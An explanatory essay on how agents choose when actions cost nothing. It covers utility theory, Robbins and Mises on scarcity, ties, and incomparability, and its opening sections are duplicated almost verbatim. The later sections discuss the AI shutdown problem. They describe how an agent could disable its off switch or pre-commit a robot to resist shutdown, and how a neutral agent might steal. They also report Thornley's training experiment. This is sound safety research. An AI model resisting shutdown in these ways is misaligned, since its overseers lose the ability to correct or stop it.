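# How agents choose when actions and resources cost nothing

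## What it means for an agent to face no costs

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses among options, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes an organisation or a computer program. In textbooks, acting nearly always uses up some of an agent's limited money, time or effort, and much of the theory concerns how the agent should weigh what it gains against what it gives up.

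An agent that faces no costs or limits may have nothing left to decide. Because it never has to give anything up, it might seem to have no reason to do one thing rather than another, which would make its choices arbitrary. Whether this is right depends on exactly what is removed along with the costs.

### Utility, cost and limits

If an agent can compare any two outcomes and its comparisons never run in a circle, a utility function can represent its preferences, at least when the set of outcomes is finite. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the agent values two outcomes equally, it is indifferent between them, and they get the same number. The numbers may show only how the agent ranks the outcomes, in which case the size of the gap between two numbers has no meaning.

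Decision theorists use lotteries to give the gaps a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. At some chance of Cardiff, a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good for this person as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it gets 0.75 when Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

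An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here that is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The orthodox theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. The zero and unit of the scale are chosen for convenience, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would work just as well.

Now for costs. A cost is what an action subtracts from the agent's utility, or uses up from its resources, apart from the outcome it brings about. Let V(x) be the expected utility of what option x brings about, c(x) the amount of some resource that x uses, k the utility the agent loses for each unit it uses, and B the total it has to spend. The agent's problem is then:

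choose x to maximize V(x) − k·c(x), subject to c(x) ≤ B.

The second half is a resource constraint, a limit on total spending that rules out some options. Economists typically model agents as maximizing utility under such constraints, and Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes how AI researchers adopted this approach. Naudé's equations treat costs and limits separately. In one, the agent maximizes utility minus a cost, which is an effect on other people. Elsewhere, Naudé limits the computational resources an agent can use to reach its decision, and also labels this limit B.

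So "no costs" can mean either that using the resource does the agent no direct harm (k is zero) or that the resource never runs out (B is infinite). An employee with twenty days of paid leave that expire in December is an example of the first case. She loses no pay by taking a day off, but she has only twenty days and must still choose when to use them, since a day taken in June is not available in August. Someone who could walk any distance but dislikes every mile is an example of the second.

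If every option costs the same, subtracting the cost lowers each option's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent that has enough resources for any of them therefore chooses as it would if they were all free.

The other feature of costless choice is that the agent needs to know less about its own preferences, which makes choosing easier. When options have costs, the agent must know how much better one outcome is than another so that it can compare the difference in value with the difference in cost. If the options are free and their outcomes certain, it only needs to know which outcome is better.

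An agent that faces no other costs still faces opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it gives up by choosing an option. Changing k or B doesn't remove this cost, because it comes from having to choose one x. Someone with free and unlimited paint can paint a given wall entirely blue or entirely red, but not both at once. Doing two actions together is an option only if they are compatible, so a costless agent that wants the results of both can get them only in that case.

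Some conflicts between options remain even when nothing is scarce. A painter who wants a wall to be both blue and red can sometimes resolve the conflict by painting a second wall, or by painting the first one blue this year and red the next. Neither solution works if the painter cares about the color of this wall today. More time also doesn't help when choosing one option permanently rules out the other. Someone who publishes a secret can no longer keep it, even with infinite time.

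### The argument for arbitrariness

The thought that costless choices must be arbitrary can be set out in steps:

1. Something guides an agent's choice only if the agent has to trade one good thing against another.
2. Trade-offs come only from scarcity.
3. An agent with no costs and no limits faces no scarcity.
4. So nothing guides the choices of such an agent.

The nearest classical source for this reasoning is the British economist Lionel Robbins. In *The Subject-Matter of Economics* (1932), he wanted to replace the definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. He objected that this definition cannot even cover wages, since the theory of wages applies to orchestra members as well as sewage collectors.

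Robbins starts again from a man living in isolation who divides his time between producing things and enjoying leisure. The man wants both, has too little of either to satisfy his wants fully, and can spend his time on either. "Therefore he has to choose", Robbins concludes, and he generalizes that economics studies conduct in which people have various ends and limited means with alternative uses.

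There is something to economize only if all of the conditions hold. The manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, Robbins notes, but if nobody could exchange it or put off using it, there was nothing to economize. This section concerns plentiful means. If somebody wants to do two things, has ample time and means for both, and has no other use for them, Robbins says their conduct has none of the forms that economics studies. "Nirvana is not necessarily single bliss", he adds; it is merely the complete satisfaction of all requirements. Air is his example of a free good, because losing a cubic foot of it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. He also allows that some creatures could have ends so limited that every good is free for them.

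This lends some support to the second and third steps but does not establish the fourth. Robbins's conclusion concerns the limits of economics, and he never claims that conduct outside them is arbitrary. The person in his Nirvana example has a definite course of action, which is to do both things.

He calls the decisions of planners in an economy without prices "arbitrary" (his quotation marks), meaning that the planners must use their own valuations instead of those of consumers and producers. But decision theory recommends that everyone use their own valuations.

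Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist whom Robbins cites, holds a stronger version of the scarcity premise. In *Human Action* (1949) he argues that only a discontented being acts, and that an almighty being would already have removed its discontent. For such a being "there is no pressure to choose", every means provides unlimited services, and the categories of ends and means do not exist. He repeats in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962) that the Almighty does not act, because it can make any state of affairs satisfactory without using means.

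Mises infers that the almighty being does not act at all, which again differs from the conclusion the argument needs, that it acts arbitrarily. He also assumes that the being's wants are already satisfied, not just that its resources are free. An agent with k = 0 and B infinite may still have unsatisfied wants, and it has to act to satisfy them even though acting costs it nothing.

### Five options

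Some small numbers show where the argument goes wrong. Suppose an agent must choose one of the options A, B and C, and on another occasion one of D and E. (Option B has nothing to do with the limit B.)

| Option | Value | Cost | Value minus cost (k = 1) | Value alone (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

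When an agent with unlimited resources chooses between A, B and C, costs make C the best option and A the worst. Without costs, A and C tie for best, and the agent no longer has any reason to avoid A merely because it uses four times as much. Economists would normally call that waste, but this agent loses nothing by using more resources. It still has a good reason to reject B, because better options are available.

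Removing costs has the opposite effect in the choice between D and E. The two options tie at 8 because of their costs, and D is better when both are free.

In general, two options tie when the difference between their values equals k times the difference between their costs. If their costs differ, this happens at exactly one value of k. That value is 1 for D and E, 0 for A and C, and 2/3 for A and B. A beats B when k is below 2/3 and loses to B when k is above it. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect more ties at k = 0 than at any other value.

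Actions that cost nothing may tie because an agent often cares only about an outcome, and many actions lead to the same outcome. For example, a parcel can reach its address by dozens of routes. If the agent cares only that the parcel arrives, only cost could make one route better than another, so without costs all the routes tie. I think much of the argument's appeal comes from cases like this one, but they are only one kind of case, and even here the agent prefers delivering the parcel to throwing it away.

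## What it means for an agent to face no costs

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses among options, given what it believes and wants. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes an organisation or a computer program. The agents in textbooks nearly always have to spend limited money, time or effort to act, and much of the theory concerns how they should weigh what they gain against what they give up.

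An agent that faces no costs or limits may have nothing left to decide. Because it never has to give anything up, it might seem to have no reason to do one thing rather than another, in which case its choices would be arbitrary. Whether this is right depends on what exactly disappears when the costs do.

### Utility, cost and limits

If an agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never run in a circle, a utility function can represent those preferences, at least when the set of outcomes is finite. The function gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers and equal numbers to outcomes it values equally, or is "indifferent" between. These numbers may show only the order of the agent's preferences, in which case the size of the gaps between them has no meaning.

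Decision theorists use lotteries to give the gaps between options a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. For some chance of Cardiff, this person will find a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it gets 0.75 when Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

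The calculation uses expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The orthodox theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. The zero and unit of the scale are chosen for convenience, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would work equally well.

Now for costs. A cost is what an action subtracts from the agent's utility, or uses up from its resources, apart from the outcome it brings about. Let V(x) be the expected utility of what option x brings about, c(x) the amount of some resource that x uses, k the utility the agent loses for each unit it uses, and B the total it has to spend. The agent's problem is then:

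choose x to maximize V(x) − k·c(x), subject to c(x) ≤ B.

The second half is a resource constraint, a limit on total spending that rules out some options. Economists typically model agents as maximizing utility under such constraints, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes how AI researchers adopted this approach. Naudé's equations treat costs and limits separately. In one, the agent maximizes utility minus a cost, which is an effect on other people. Elsewhere, Naudé limits the computational resources an agent can use to reach its decision, and also labels this limit B.

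"No costs" can mean two different things. Setting k to zero removes the penalty for using the resource, while making B infinite removes the limit on how much the agent can use. An employee with twenty days of paid leave that expire in December loses no pay by taking a day off, but cannot take a twenty-first. The leave is still scarce, so the employee has to economize, since a day taken in June is not available in August. Someone who could walk any distance but dislikes every mile has no limit but still faces a penalty.

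If every option costs the same, subtracting the cost lowers every option's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent that faces equal costs and can afford every option therefore chooses just as it would if everything were free.

The other feature of costless choice is that it can be easier, because the agent needs to know less about its own preferences. When options have costs, the agent must know how much better one outcome is than another to weigh the difference in value against the difference in cost. When options are free and their outcomes are certain, it only needs to know which outcome is better.

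Opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative an agent gives up by choosing an option, remains even when actions and resources are free. No setting of k or B removes it, because it comes from having to choose one x. If two actions are compatible, doing both counts as another option, and a costless agent that wants both results can choose it. Incompatible actions offer no such option, so someone with free and unlimited paint still can't paint a wall entirely blue and entirely red at once.

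Conflicts between options don't always come from scarcity. More walls or more time would sometimes resolve the painter's conflict, since the painter could use a different color on each wall, or paint the same wall blue this year and red the next. But neither helps if the painter cares about the color of this wall today. Extra resources also don't help when choosing one option permanently rules out the other. For example, someone who publishes a secret can't go on keeping it, even with infinite time.

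### The argument for arbitrariness

The thought that costless choices must be arbitrary runs roughly as follows:

1. Something guides an agent's choice only if the agent has to trade one good thing against another.
2. Trade-offs come only from scarcity.
3. An agent with no costs and no limits faces no scarcity.
4. So nothing guides the choices of such an agent.

The nearest classical source for this reasoning is *The Subject-Matter of Economics* by the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932). Robbins wanted to replace the definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. He objected that this definition cannot even cover wages, since the theory of wages applies to orchestra members as well as sewage collectors.

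Robbins starts from a man living in isolation who divides his time between producing things and enjoying leisure. The man wants both, does not have enough of either to satisfy his wants fully, and can spend his time on either one. "Therefore he has to choose", Robbins concludes, and he generalizes that economics studies conduct in which people have various ends and limited means with alternative uses.

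Robbins's conditions for economizing must all hold. He notes that the manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or put off using it, there was nothing to economize. If somebody wants to do two things, has ample time and means for both, and has no other use for them, Robbins says their conduct has none of the forms that economics studies. "Nirvana is not necessarily single bliss", he adds; it is merely the complete satisfaction of all requirements. His example of a free good is air, because losing a cubic foot of it requires no sacrifice. He allows that there could be creatures with ends so limited that every good is free for them.

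This lends some support to the second and third steps but does not establish the fourth. Robbins's conclusion concerns the limits of economics, and he does not claim that conduct outside them is arbitrary. The person in his Nirvana example still has a definite course of action, which is to do both things.

He does call the decisions of planners in an economy without prices "arbitrary", in quotation marks. He means that the planners must decide by their own valuations instead of those of consumers and producers, but in decision theory, every agent should decide by its own valuations.

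Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist whom Robbins cites, holds a stronger version of the scarcity premise. In *Human Action* (1949) he argues that only a discontented being acts, and that an almighty being would have removed its discontent long ago. For such a being "there is no pressure to choose", every means provides unlimited services, and the categories of ends and means do not exist. He repeats the point in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962), where he argues that the Almighty does not act, because it can make any state of affairs satisfactory without using means.

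Mises infers that the almighty being does not act at all, whereas the argument needs it to act arbitrarily. His inference also assumes that the being's wants are already satisfied, which is a much stronger condition than having free resources. An agent with k = 0 and B infinite may still have unsatisfied wants, and it would have to act, at no cost, to satisfy them.

### Five options

Some small numbers show where the argument goes wrong. Suppose an agent must choose one of the options A, B and C, and on another occasion one of D and E. (Option B has nothing to do with the limit B.)

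| Option | Value | Cost | Value minus cost (k = 1) | Value alone (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

In the choice between A, B and C with no limit on resources, costs make C the best option and A the worst. Without costs, A and C tie, and the agent no longer has any reason to avoid A merely because it uses four times as much. B still loses because something better is available.

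Removing costs has the opposite effect in the choice between D and E. The two options tie at 8 when they have costs, but D is better when both are free.

More generally, two options tie when the difference between their values equals k times the difference between their costs. If their costs differ, they tie at exactly one value of k. That value is 1 for D and E, 0 for A and C, and 2/3 for A and B. A beats B when k is below 2/3 and loses to it when k is above 2/3. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect more ties at k = 0 than at any other value.

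One possible reason is that an agent often cares only about an outcome, and many actions lead to the same outcome, as when a parcel can reach its address by dozens of routes. Only their costs could make one of these actions better than another, so without costs they are all equally good. Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from cases like this. But even here, the agent prefers delivering the parcel to throwing it away.

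The agent's choice also depends on whether resources are unlimited as well as free. If k stays at zero but the agent is again limited to 3 units, it doesn't have enough units for A. C is then the only best option, as it was when resources had a price.

The first premise is false, even for ordinary choices that have costs. At k = 1 the agent picks C without trading anything off, because C is as good as A and costs less, and is better than B at the same cost. The second premise leaves out incompatible actions, which force trade-offs on an agent however much it owns. The third premise is true only if the limit is removed as well as the price.

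A costless agent's preferences still determine what it does, even if "choosing" is defined as weighing one good against another, so that taking the better of two free things does not count. A defender of the argument could adopt that definition, but the argument would then show only that the costless agent does not choose in this special sense.

### Free does not mean infallible

An agent that faces no costs may still fail to do what it chooses. That it always succeeds is a separate assumption, which the philosopher John Pollock calls "action omnipotence". In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), he argues that the standard rule makes sense only for actions that an agent can perform infallibly, and that no such actions appear to exist.

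Suppose someone would enjoy a film more than an evening at home with a book, but can only reach the cinema by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected utility of going to the film is an average over what happens if the person goes, so it leaves out the chance that they never get there. Pollock defines an infallibly performable action as one that the agent is certain to be able to try, and certain to succeed at if it tries. The definition needs the first condition because sometimes an agent cannot even try, as when someone who has watched a wooden block burn to nothing cannot try to paint it red.

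In another of Pollock's cases, a person will get $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is currently paralysed and may not recover. The sensible choice depends on the chance of recovery, even though neither wiggle has a significant cost. Trying the right finger is better only if that chance is above one in ten. By contrast, someone who strains at a boulder with a pry bar may use a lot of energy and pull a muscle whether or not the boulder moves. Pollock therefore attaches the costs of execution to the attempt, and does not discount them by the chance of success.

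He fixes this by multiplying the probability that the agent will be able to try an action by the extra expected utility of trying it over doing nothing. Using the total expected utility instead can favour the wrong action. Suppose an agent gets $10 whatever it does. One action would add $10 more, but the agent has only a 50% chance of being able to attempt it. Another would add $1 for certain. Multiplying the totals by these probabilities gives $10 for the first action and $11 for the second, which wrongly favours the second. Multiplying only the extra amounts gives $5 for the first and $1 for the second.

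A careless comparison can also assign value to an action that has no cost and no point. Pollock's example is holding a twenty-dollar bill and rotating it through a full turn. If the agent's only hope of owning such a bill is a one-in-a-million lottery, then it is $20 richer in any situation where it can rotate the bill, and the comparison may wrongly count that money as part of the rotation's value. Pollock therefore compares trying with doing nothing *in the situation where the agent could have tried*. The rotation is then worth nothing, the same as sitting still.

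An agent whose actions are free can still have reason to prefer one action to another, because one may be more likely to succeed. Suppose two routes lead to the same outcome, worth 10, and failure is worth 0. If one route works nine times in ten and the other six times in ten, their expected utilities are 9 and 6, so they don't tie. More options tie if the agent is also sure of success, but that is a much stronger assumption.

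Even when actions cost nothing, an agent needs to describe its options without assuming things it does not know. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone deciding whether to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If the person lists "eat a blueberry" as an option, the calculation leaves out the risk of poison.

Schwarz considers whether tryings, intentions or decisions could serve as options that are safely within the agent's control, and finds them all inadequate. A marksman, for example, controls his aim far more finely than he could state in a decision. For the problem above, it is enough to treat x as an attempt and include the chance of failure in V(x), though Schwarz would not consider that a complete answer.

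### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People can mean at least four things when they call a choice arbitrary, and the choices of an agent that faces no costs may be arbitrary in only one of these senses.

They may mean that the agent's preferences leave several options tied. The optimal set, which contains every option with the highest expected utility, then has more than one member, as with A and C when both cost nothing. But the agent can choose any option only within that set, and a small change in value can break the tie. If the value of A rose to 10.1, the agent would have a reason to take it.

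A different complaint is that an observer can learn nothing about the agent's goals from this behaviour. Someone who gives up four units of utility for an option, when they could have done nothing, shows that the option is worth at least four units more to them than doing nothing. If they take it for free, an observer learns only that it is no worse to them than doing nothing. The agent that picks D over E when both are free has a decisive reason for its choice, but an observer cannot tell whether D is slightly better, much better or just as good.

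The choice may also depend on an arbitrary starting point. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, before it sees evidence or deliberates. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and opening either door is free. An agent that starts out 60% confident in the left door will open the left one, and an agent that starts out 40% confident in it will open the right one. They have the same goal and the same evidence, and neither is indifferent between the doors. If neither prior is better justified than the other, the difference in their choices has no justification either. Naudé notes that how agents should arrive at their priors is disputed.

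Finally, there may be no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the main challenges to expected utility theory. Suppose an agent can name any whole number from zero up, and naming n brings n units of utility but uses n units of a resource, each of which costs k units of utility. With k = 0 and a limit of 100, the agent should name 100. Without the limit, every number is worse than the next one, so no two options tie and the optimal set is empty. The same is true at k = 1/2, where the resource isn't free but each further unit still brings more utility than it costs. At k = 2, the best number is zero.

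## Choosing between equally good options

When several options are tied for best, an agent's preferences give it no reason to choose one over another. How often a costless agent faces such ties depends mostly on what it cares about.

### How often options tie

Suppose an agent has a million options whose values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The chance that any two values match is zero, because the range contains infinitely many numbers. The agent will therefore almost certainly have a single best option, even if all the options are free. If the values were random whole numbers from 1 to 100, about ten thousand options would tie for best.

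Real options rarely have independent values. Many of them, like the parcel's routes, lead to outcomes that don't differ in any way the agent cares about.

Take an agent that only cares whether a door is open after ten steps. At each step it can push or wait, and one push opens the door for good. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of pushes and waits. Only waiting ten times leaves the door closed, so when pushing is free the other 1,023 sequences all tie. Small costs shrink this set quickly:

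| What matters besides the open door | Best plan | Sequences tied for best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Push at least once | 1,023 |
| A small cost per push | Push exactly once | 10 |
| A small penalty for each step of delay | Push at the first step, then do anything | 512 |
| Both the cost and the penalty | Push at the first step, then wait | 1 |

The costs have to be small compared with the value of an open door, because if a push cost more than that value, the agent would wait ten times.

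All but one of this agent's options are optimal, but this is weak evidence that costless choices are arbitrary, because the number of optimal options depends on how finely the example divides time. With twenty shorter steps, 1,048,575 sequences would tie. The door ends up open in all of them, so the agent would have no more control over anything it cares about.

Costs can also create ties, as they did between D and E in the earlier table. Suppose each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, and the agent must choose a sequence in advance. With n pushes, the door opens with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, so if pushing is free, the one best sequence is to push all ten times. If each push instead costs 1% of the value of an open door, the agent should push exactly six times, because the sixth push raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points and the seventh by only 0.8. The 210 ways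 to fit six pushes into ten steps all tie.

### Buridan's ass

The best-known story about a tie is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to either. The name comes from the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, but Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, points out that the Persian theologian al-Ghazali had already described a man stuck between two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a capacity to differentiate between two similar things. Leibniz thought that a choice without a preference would violate the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. In his view, small perceptions always incline a person toward one option.

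Champagne relies on a distinction that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People choose when they prefer one option, and they pick when they are indifferent between the options. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of soup is picking.

The argument that picking does no harm is simple. The ass can choose the left bale, the right bale or neither. If a bale is worth 10 and starving is worth 0, starving is the worst option, and expected utility theory rules it out. The ass could pick a bale by tossing a coin, going left out of habit or walking towards whichever it saw first, and it would lose nothing by any of these methods.

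Champagne thinks ties still expose a gap in the theory of rational choice. The ass eventually eats from one bale, and he argues that its indifference can't explain why it ate from that one, because indifference may come before an action but can't prompt it.

Champagne rejects several explanations of how agents select between equally good options. One is that the options only seem equal because the agent lacks information, so a shopper would prefer one can if she knew it weighed slightly more. Champagne replies that telling her the weight changes the situation the theory was supposed to explain, and that the problem returns when the cans match perfectly or she stops caring about the difference. Another explanation is that something like better lighting draws the agent to one option without the agent noticing. Champagne thinks this turns picking back into choosing, and he finds it at least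 as plausible that agents have a separate capacity to pick.

He is right that utilities alone can't predict which can the shopper takes, but explaining the pick doesn't require a separate capacity. A program that searches a list for the highest value and returns the first one it finds will pick the same option every time. The order of the list causes the pick, although the program has no preference for options near the top. Similarly, better lighting can cause a pick without giving the shopper a reason for it. The theory doesn't predict the pick, but that doesn't make the pick a mistake. For the door agent, the theory predicts that the door will be open, but almost nothing about when the agent will push it.

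### When a small improvement changes nothing

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it values them equally or because it finds them incomparable. The standard way to tell these cases apart is the small-improvement test, which goes back to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and plain mint ice cream. They prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still have no preference between it and pistachio. If pistachio and plain mint were equally good, adding the chips would make the mint better than the pistachio. It doesn't, so the two flavours must be incomparable. A single utility function can't represent these preferences, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint while giving mint with chocolate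 chips a higher number than plain mint.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a more serious case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student must either join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. Even if he could contribute slightly more to the war than he first thought, he would still be torn. Some philosophers think the choice is hard only because he doesn't know which option is better. Wang holds the more common view that it would stay hard even if he could predict every consequence.

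Costs affect the two kinds of case differently. A cost makes an option slightly worse, so adding one is the small-improvement test in reverse. If two free options are equally good, charging for one of them makes the other better, however low the charge. But the student's choice between joining the Free French and staying at home is hard whether or not he has to pay for the train ticket.

When options are incomparable, there may also be no highest expected utility, and so no optimal set as defined above. The natural replacement is the set of available options that the agent does not rank below any other. In the ice cream shop, this set contains both pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but not plain mint.

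Swapping freely between options is less safe when an agent has no preference between them but doesn't consider them equally good. Suppose someone swaps mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and later swaps the pistachio for plain mint. They had no preference against either swap, but they have lost the chips for nothing. Decision theorists call a series of trades that exploits an agent's preferences in this way a money pump. It can't happen to an agent whose free swaps are all between equally good options. Thornley answers that other agents can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, refusing plain mint because they remember giving up something better. This is clearly possible, though some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect such a choice.

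Whether picking is appropriate may depend on the stakes. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to pick between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks tossing a coin would often seem inappropriate in a case like the student's. People facing such a choice can often form a preference by deliberating, even without learning anything new. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this, or even recognise that options are incomparable, because their designers built them to optimise.

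### Agents that would not pay to stay on

Thornley wants to use incomparability to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build useful AI agents that don't resist when people try to turn them off. This is hard because an agent can usually achieve more of its goals by staying on.

Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, meaning histories in which shutdown comes after the same number of steps. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer five paperclips to four over the same period, but would have no preference between a short history with one paperclip and a long history with a million. Making the agent exactly indifferent between short and long histories would not be enough, because a slight improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the short one would give it a reason to seek it.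 Thornley calls this balance a "knife edge". Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, agrees that the proposal needs incomparability between histories with different shutdown times.

Thornley defines preferring an option as choosing it every time, and lacking a preference as choosing at random. This raises the worry that the agent will decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when shutdown will come. Whether the agent resists or allows shutdown, its history could be short or long, so the two options differ only in how likely each length is.

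Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if a shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of a free ice cream, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. When the results are histories of different lengths, this assumption gives a condition he calls Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

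His main example gives a paperclip-making agent a choice between allowing shutdown and spending the equivalent of one paperclip to resist it:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown.

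This reasoning needs a premise that Thornley calls "Resisting Shutdown is Costly". For every way of resisting shutdown, there must be a way of allowing it that could lead to all the same lengths. The agent must prefer allowing shutdown for at least one of these lengths and find it at least as good as resisting for the rest. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

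This justification fails if resisting uses no resources. Suppose the agent in the table can resist without losing a paperclip. Both actions now give it 1 paperclip if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late, so it does not prefer allowing shutdown for either length. Thornley assumes that an agent picks at random between the options that it doesn't disprefer to any other, so it would resist some of the time. This is still an improvement on the agent that maximizes expected paperclips, which would resist every time.

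But "some of the time" could mean nearly always. If the agent can permanently disable its off switch, doing so once is enough, as a single push was in the door example. Given ten free opportunities and an even chance of taking each one, it would disable the switch with probability 1,023/1,024. Thornley's assumptions don't fix the chance at one half, but any fixed chance above zero makes disabling the switch nearly certain over enough opportunities.

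Even when resources are free, an agent may have to give something up to resist shutdown. If it can either disable the shutdown button or make a paperclip in a given step, but not both, disabling the button means making one fewer paperclip. The premise that resistance requires a sacrifice fails when the agent can resist and still do everything else it wants to do. In Thornley's example, the most convenient place for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button. He calls this resistance accidental and recommends having several buttons, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

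People could also train the agent to dislike resisting. Even a weak dislike would give an agent with unlimited resources a reason not to resist, although Thornley doubts that training could make the dislike strong and general enough to work alone. The theorem he uses to motivate the problem assumes that agents don't care whether they have tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some natural responses reject this assumption.

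A more awkward objection concerns plans made in advance. Suppose a coin toss will reveal how much the agent can earn, and before the toss it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the agent can earn the higher amount. The robot makes long histories with high earnings more common. In Thornley's example, this raises expected earnings over a long history from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves earnings over a short history at $2. If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it, and so to arrange resistance to shutdown.

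Thornley gives two replies, both of which depend on costs. The first is that such robots will cost something, and at a cost of $1 the agent no longer builds one. On the simplest version of his rule, which adds up the expected earnings for each length with equal weight, any cost above about 42 cents is enough. The second is that the agent would build the robot in the cheapest way, which people would probably notice.

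Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1% chance of shutdown before it can earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutdown before it can earn the $100. Working earns $100 in expectation and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether shutdown comes before or after the $100. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but argues that people can still turn the agent off and retrain it to care about breaking the law.

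### Training agents to pick at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Each agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

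Ordinary training rewards the agent for the coins alone, so it learns to press the button. The researchers instead reduced the reward for repeating a length. They grouped the runs into batches of 64, and in each run a coin worth c earned the agent

(c/m) × 0.9^(N − (r − 1)/L),

where m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, N is how often it has already chosen that length in the batch, r is the number of the current run, and L is the number of possible lengths. If the first two runs were both long, collecting the best coin in the third earns 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. The researchers proved that the best it can do is to choose each length equally often at random and then collect as much as possible within that length.

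They trained ten agents with each kind of reward for 131,072 runs. They measured neutrality using entropy, which is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for an agent that chooses both equally often. The ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and the agents with the new reward averaged 0.99. They also measured usefulness, the share of the coins available at its chosen length that an agent collects. It was 0.94 for the ordinary agents and 0.90 for the others, and both kinds learned at about the same speed.

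In a separate test, the researchers stopped adjusting for how much each length offered and varied the value of one of two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth anywhere from a tenth of the other to ten times as much. But 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time reaches it. The researchers argue that even a biased random choice is enough, because an agent that could have chosen a length directly but leaves it to a biased coin flip would be foolish to give anything up to bias the flip further.

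Thornley and colleagues conclude that making agents neutral reduces performance only slightly. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, in which he includes theirs, reduce performance greatly. The grid experiment can't settle this, because its measure of usefulness ignores what an agent loses by choosing a short run. An agent that always presses the button can collect a coin worth 3 every time, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5, but both can get the maximum usefulness score. Thornley expects this loss to disappear in the real world, where the agent can't directly choose the length of its run, but the researchers have not yet tested that.

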